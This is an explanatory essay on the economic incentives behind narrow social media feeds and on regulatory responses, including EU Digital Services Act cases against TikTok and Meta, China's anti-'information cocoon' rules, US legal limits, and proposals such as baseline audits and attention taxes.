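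Competition can lead services to adopt features that their users dislike. Suppose two video apps evenly split a person's 60 free minutes each evening. If only one app adds autoplay, it gets 40 minutes and its rival gets 20. If both add it, each gets 30 minutes again, and the person enjoys both apps less. A single app would already have all 60 minutes, so it would gain no time from autoplay and might lose users who found it annoying. A narrow feed could have the same effect as autoplay if familiar videos are better at keeping someone watching for the next minute.

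Competition also affects advertising prices. Prat and Valletti (2022), in *Attention Oligopoly*, treat platforms as brokers that sell access to their users' attention and know what those users like to buy. For example, a new running-shoe brand may want to reach a particular runner. If the runner uses three independently owned services, the brand can try to buy an ad on any of them. If one company owns all three, it can sell the runner's attention to established brands at a higher price and leave the new brand out. Prat and Valletti find that greater concentration can raise ad prices and reduce the number of ads sold to new firms. The size of the harm depends on which platforms each person uses.

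A change in ad prices alone doesn't favour a narrow feed or a varied one. If every ad earns 20 percent more, both feeds bring in 20 percent more, so the revenue r still cancels out of the break-even rule. But the runner example suggests that a platform gains more from attention that advertisers can't buy elsewhere. That gives it a reason to take users' time from rivals as well as to keep its own users.

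There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. In the Facebook experiment, replacing targeted ads with ones meant for other users cut time on Facebook by 13 percent in the long run but had little effect on use of rival services. This suggests that competition threatens Facebook less than the second row of the table implies, although people might react differently to a dull feed than to badly chosen ads. The campus experiment on TikTok and Instagram also found that many people stay because their friends do, which limits how many users a better rival can attract. Instagram's goal of passing TikTok in time spent shows that at least one firm is competing for users' time.

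### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain the main factors their recommenders use, but it doesn't specify how varied a feed must be. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone likes. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to wellbeing and public debate, and to take effective steps against them.

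Judging by the experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, the option without profiling lowers viewing among the people who choose it. But it isn't the default on most services, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) points out that only a fraction of users typically adopt such controls. The firm therefore loses little. A feed without profiling also isn't necessarily varied, since it could show everyone the same popular football clips.

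#### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against very large platforms, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken it. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission is concerned about repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image.

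Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, that the case against TikTok was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender. According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos, which may be harmless individually but damaging in a long series. Mental health specialists and system designers helped the Commission examine roughly 20,000 videos.

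TikTok already tries to break up such series, which it calls "Concentrated Content". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company's 2025 risk assessment deals with them. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid recommending many similar videos in a row on themes that repetition could make harmful. But TikTok doesn't state in the assessment how much repetition the models allow. A rule against showing two such videos in a row would still let someone who watches 200 videos a day see 100 of them.

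Isola also criticises TikTok's evidence that the remaining risk is only "medium". That evidence includes the number of videos the company removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number it removes doesn't show how often someone still sees a fifth video on the same theme. A better measure would compare how often, and for how long, people see harmful sequences before and after the company changes the feed.

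The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok's attempts to diversify don't reduce repetition enough. It also found that pressing "not interested" may have little effect because the recommender gives more weight to viewing time. It suggested that TikTok could stop using viewing time to choose videos, rely more on what users say they want, make the controls easier to find and test the recommender regularly. These remedies would change the software's objective, which matters more to the incentive argument than adding a few unrelated videos.

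TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said its users have direct control over what they see. The company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that the EU's case against TikTok should lead to binding design rules instead of small adjustments. Dittmer cites Amnesty International research, which found that the feed could draw children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. This is a strong argument for limiting repetition on those themes, but not on harmless ones such as knitting. The suggested remedies also wouldn't necessarily widen the range of political views users see. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, choosing tweets by users' stated preferences produced a calmer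 timeline with fewer posts from political opponents.

#### What a fine adds to the calculation

If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine TikTok up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. At that level, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

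Suppose a platform earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, and a more varied European feed would permanently lower that revenue by 5 percent. The platform would lose 1 percent of its worldwide revenue each year. The maximum fine, 6 percent of annual worldwide revenue, would equal six years of that loss. But if the firm expects a one-in-four chance of a fine, and a fine of only a quarter of the maximum, the expected cost is less than 0.4 percent of one year's revenue. It would then be cheaper to keep the narrow feed and risk the fine, unless the Commission kept imposing the periodic penalties that the DSA allows for continued non-compliance.

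Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* that past fines have been much lower than the maximum and that DSA cases have no fixed deadlines. A delay reduces the present cost of a fine and gives the firm more time to earn money from the existing feed. The Commission has said it wants to fix the problem, not punish the company, and that TikTok had been cooperative so far. A negotiated change could therefore come sooner than a fine.

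### Rules on variety and rules on compulsive use

Most of the other European cases concern how hard it is to stop using an app. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) objected to infinite scroll, automatic play, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission wanted TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen breaks and adapt the recommender. The Commission also considered TikTok's existing time limits too easy to dismiss.

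In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook. NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reports that Meta could be fined billions of euros if it doesn't change key features. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists features, including personalised recommendations, that closely match those listed for TikTok.

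A firm could comply with a rule on compulsive use without making its feed more varied, for instance by stopping the scroll after 20 minutes of football. It could also make its feed both more varied and harder to stop using, as YouTube did when removing near-duplicates increased viewing. The table separates the aims of reducing compulsive use and increasing variety.

| Measure | Limits repetition or requires variety | Limits compulsive use | Stage |
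|---|---|---|---|
| EU case on TikTok's "rabbit holes" | Yes, on potentially harmful themes | Indirectly | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| EU case on TikTok's addictive design | No | Yes | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
| EU case on Instagram and Facebook | No | Yes | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| Proposed EU Kids Act | Indirectly, for children | Yes | Under negotiation |
| Proposed EU Digital Fairness Act | No | Yes | Commission draft due in November 2026 |
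| China's recommender rules | Yes | Yes | In force since March 2022 |
| US lawsuits over addictive design | No | Yes | Trials during 2026 |

The Kids Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. A platform could comply by adding survey answers to its ranking formula, but the feed might remain just as narrow if children say they want more of the same. According to Isola, the Digital Fairness Act may require firms to let people turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

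#### China's campaign against information cocoons

Chinese regulators have addressed variety more directly. "Information cocoon" is the usual Chinese term for something close to a filter bubble. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, require services to let people turn off personalised recommendations. The rules also prohibit algorithms that lead users into addiction, and they encourage services to remove duplicates and spread out similar items.

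In a campaign from November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies told platforms to build safeguards against information cocoons and make recommendations more varied. They also prohibited platforms from pushing highly similar content to keep users hooked. A platform under such rules must weigh lost viewing against the risk of punishment, so it may add variety even if retention doesn't improve.

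The results are harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues ran simulated viewers on Bilibili and found that they still received a narrowing range of categories, but the study had no version of Bilibili without such rules for comparison. The policy is also a poor model for anyone mainly concerned with viewpoint diversity. The same 2022 rules require services to promote "mainstream values" and display approved material prominently. A feed can comply by showing a wide range of hobbies, music and official news while leaving out political dissent.

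#### Legal limits in the United States

The American lawsuits described earlier concern features that allegedly make young people use apps compulsively. They mainly affect the calculation by making extra viewing by young users riskier for a firm. A company that expects to pay damages for harmful overuse may accept a design that people watch somewhat less. But the suits don't give it a reason to prefer a varied feed to a narrow one if people watch both for the same length of time.

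A rule directly requiring platforms to show varied content would face serious legal obstacles. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) describes three. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The First Amendment limits the government's power to decide which speech people see. Trade secret law lets companies keep the details of their recommenders from outsiders. A rule requiring every user's election content to be half left-leaning and half right-leaning would be especially vulnerable to legal challenge, because officials would have to classify political speech and tell companies how much of each kind to show.

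In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court strengthened part of this objection by treating a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. The majority left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, and engagement-ranked feeds can come close to that. Even if the government could regulate such feeds more freely, requiring them to show particular opinions would still raise First Amendment problems.

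### Ranking by long-term user value

In its 2025 report *Better Feeds*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, calls for recommenders that serve "long-term user value". The institute defines this as people's considered, forward-looking preferences. The best evidence of these preferences would come from users' deliberate choices, such as settings or instructions about what they want to see. The accounts they follow could provide weaker evidence.

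Since most people don't use such controls, a platform could survey a sample of users and train a model to predict how the others would answer. It could also bring small groups together to discuss what the recommender should aim for, and apply their conclusions more widely. Outside researchers could then ask users whether they regretted the time they spent or felt they had lost control. Widespread regret would suggest that the platform had chosen the wrong goal.

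This would remove a direct reward for clicks that people later regret. A user who keeps clicking on celebrity gossip but asks for more science would get more science. The platform might lose viewing at first. Unless retention rose enough to make up for that loss, a profit-seeking platform would adopt the change only under pressure from users or regulators.

The proposal respects users' choices, which limits how much variety it can produce. Someone who sincerely wants only football or only agreeable politics should get exactly that. A person's considered preferences may also leave out how a narrow feed affects everyone else, as explained in the earlier externality argument. The institute deliberately lets platforms choose their own methods. That makes the idea workable for different services, but it also lets a firm choose the survey question that gives the most convenient answer, so the outside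 check for regret is important.

### Comparing a feed with a baseline

Cen and colleagues propose a rule that compares each user's feed with a baseline, such as recent posts from the accounts that person follows, so regulators don't have to define good content. The platform may choose and reorder content, but its feed must give the user similar information to the baseline. An auditor measures similarity by checking whether the two feeds would lead to noticeably different beliefs and decisions. The auditor needs to run the recommender and examine its output, but doesn't need the code or users' private data.

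A simplified version shows how such an audit can make variety profitable. Suppose political items score −1 if they favour the left, 0 if they are neutral and +1 if they favour the right. A user's baseline averages 0, and the audit requires the platform's ten-slot feed to average 0 too. The user clicks on right-leaning items with probability 0.30, neutral ones with 0.22 and left-leaning ones with 0.20.

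| Feed | Average score | Expected clicks | Passes the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten right-leaning items | +1 | 3.0 | No |
| Ten neutral items | 0 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Five from each side | 0 | 2.5 | Yes |

The platform would show only right-leaning items without the audit, but under the audit its most profitable feed contains both sides, because each left-leaning item lets it include one of the right-leaning items the user prefers. The audit still lowers clicks by 17 percent compared with the original feed. Cen and colleagues find that the loss need not be large, and that when a platform can comply and remain profitable, it has no incentive to create echo chambers.

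The variety the audit produces depends on the baseline. If the user follows only right-leaning accounts, the baseline averages close to +1 and ten right-leaning items pass. Cen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with conspiracy theories, which the audit wouldn't remove from the feed of someone who had chosen to follow them. They recommend using the audit alongside other rules. The audit mainly stops the platform from making people's feeds narrower than their own choices would. This avoids much of the free-speech objection, since publishers who lose readers under the rule do so because of users' choices, not because officials disliked their content.

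A recommender also influences which accounts people follow, as the experiment on X showed, so its earlier effects can become part of the baseline. The method suits a service built around followed accounts better than one such as TikTok, where most videos come from strangers and it is less clear what people would see without the recommender.

### Taxing attention and advertising

Lee and Sundaram (2026), in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, propose a tax that the platform itself would impose on people who post. Users would have budgets for buying places in their followers' feeds, and software would bid on their behalf. If one place were available and the bids were 5, 3 and 2, the highest bidder would win and pay 3, which is what the place was worth to the next-highest bidder. This kind of auction gives people a reason to bid what a place is worth to them.

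The tax reduces the budgets of users whose posts score badly on measures such as misinformation or toxicity. This makes harmful content more expensive to post without deleting it. Suppose two people each have 100 tokens and a place in one follower's feed costs 10, so each can reach ten followers. If the tax takes half of one person's tokens because of toxic posts, that person can reach only five.

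In simulations based on a real social network, the auctions gave posters 36.3 percent more value from the attention they received than other feed algorithms did. They also spread attention more evenly among posters. That could help aggregate diversity if the newly visible people post about different things, but the auction doesn't reward showing one reader several subjects or opinions. The auction also depends on a scoring system that identifies bad posts correctly. Whoever controls that system decides whose speech becomes more expensive, and the system could score an honest but angry political post as toxic.

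Governments could instead tax advertising revenue, which can make users better off in a model by Acemoglu and colleagues. But a tax on all advertising revenue, like a change in ad prices, changes the revenue from a narrow feed and a varied one by the same proportion, so whichever was more profitable before the tax remains so.

The tax can still have an indirect effect if it leads a platform to earn more from subscriptions. Suppose a platform earns half its income from ads and half from subscriptions, so that a 10 percent fall in viewing costs it 5 percent of its income. After a 20 percent tax on its ad revenue, the same fall costs it 4.4 percent of its remaining income, which makes variety only slightly more attractive. A government could have a larger effect by taxing repetition itself, for example by charging a platform for every item on a subject beyond a set share of someone's feed. Officials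 would then have to decide which items count as the same subject and, for political content, which opinions count as different.
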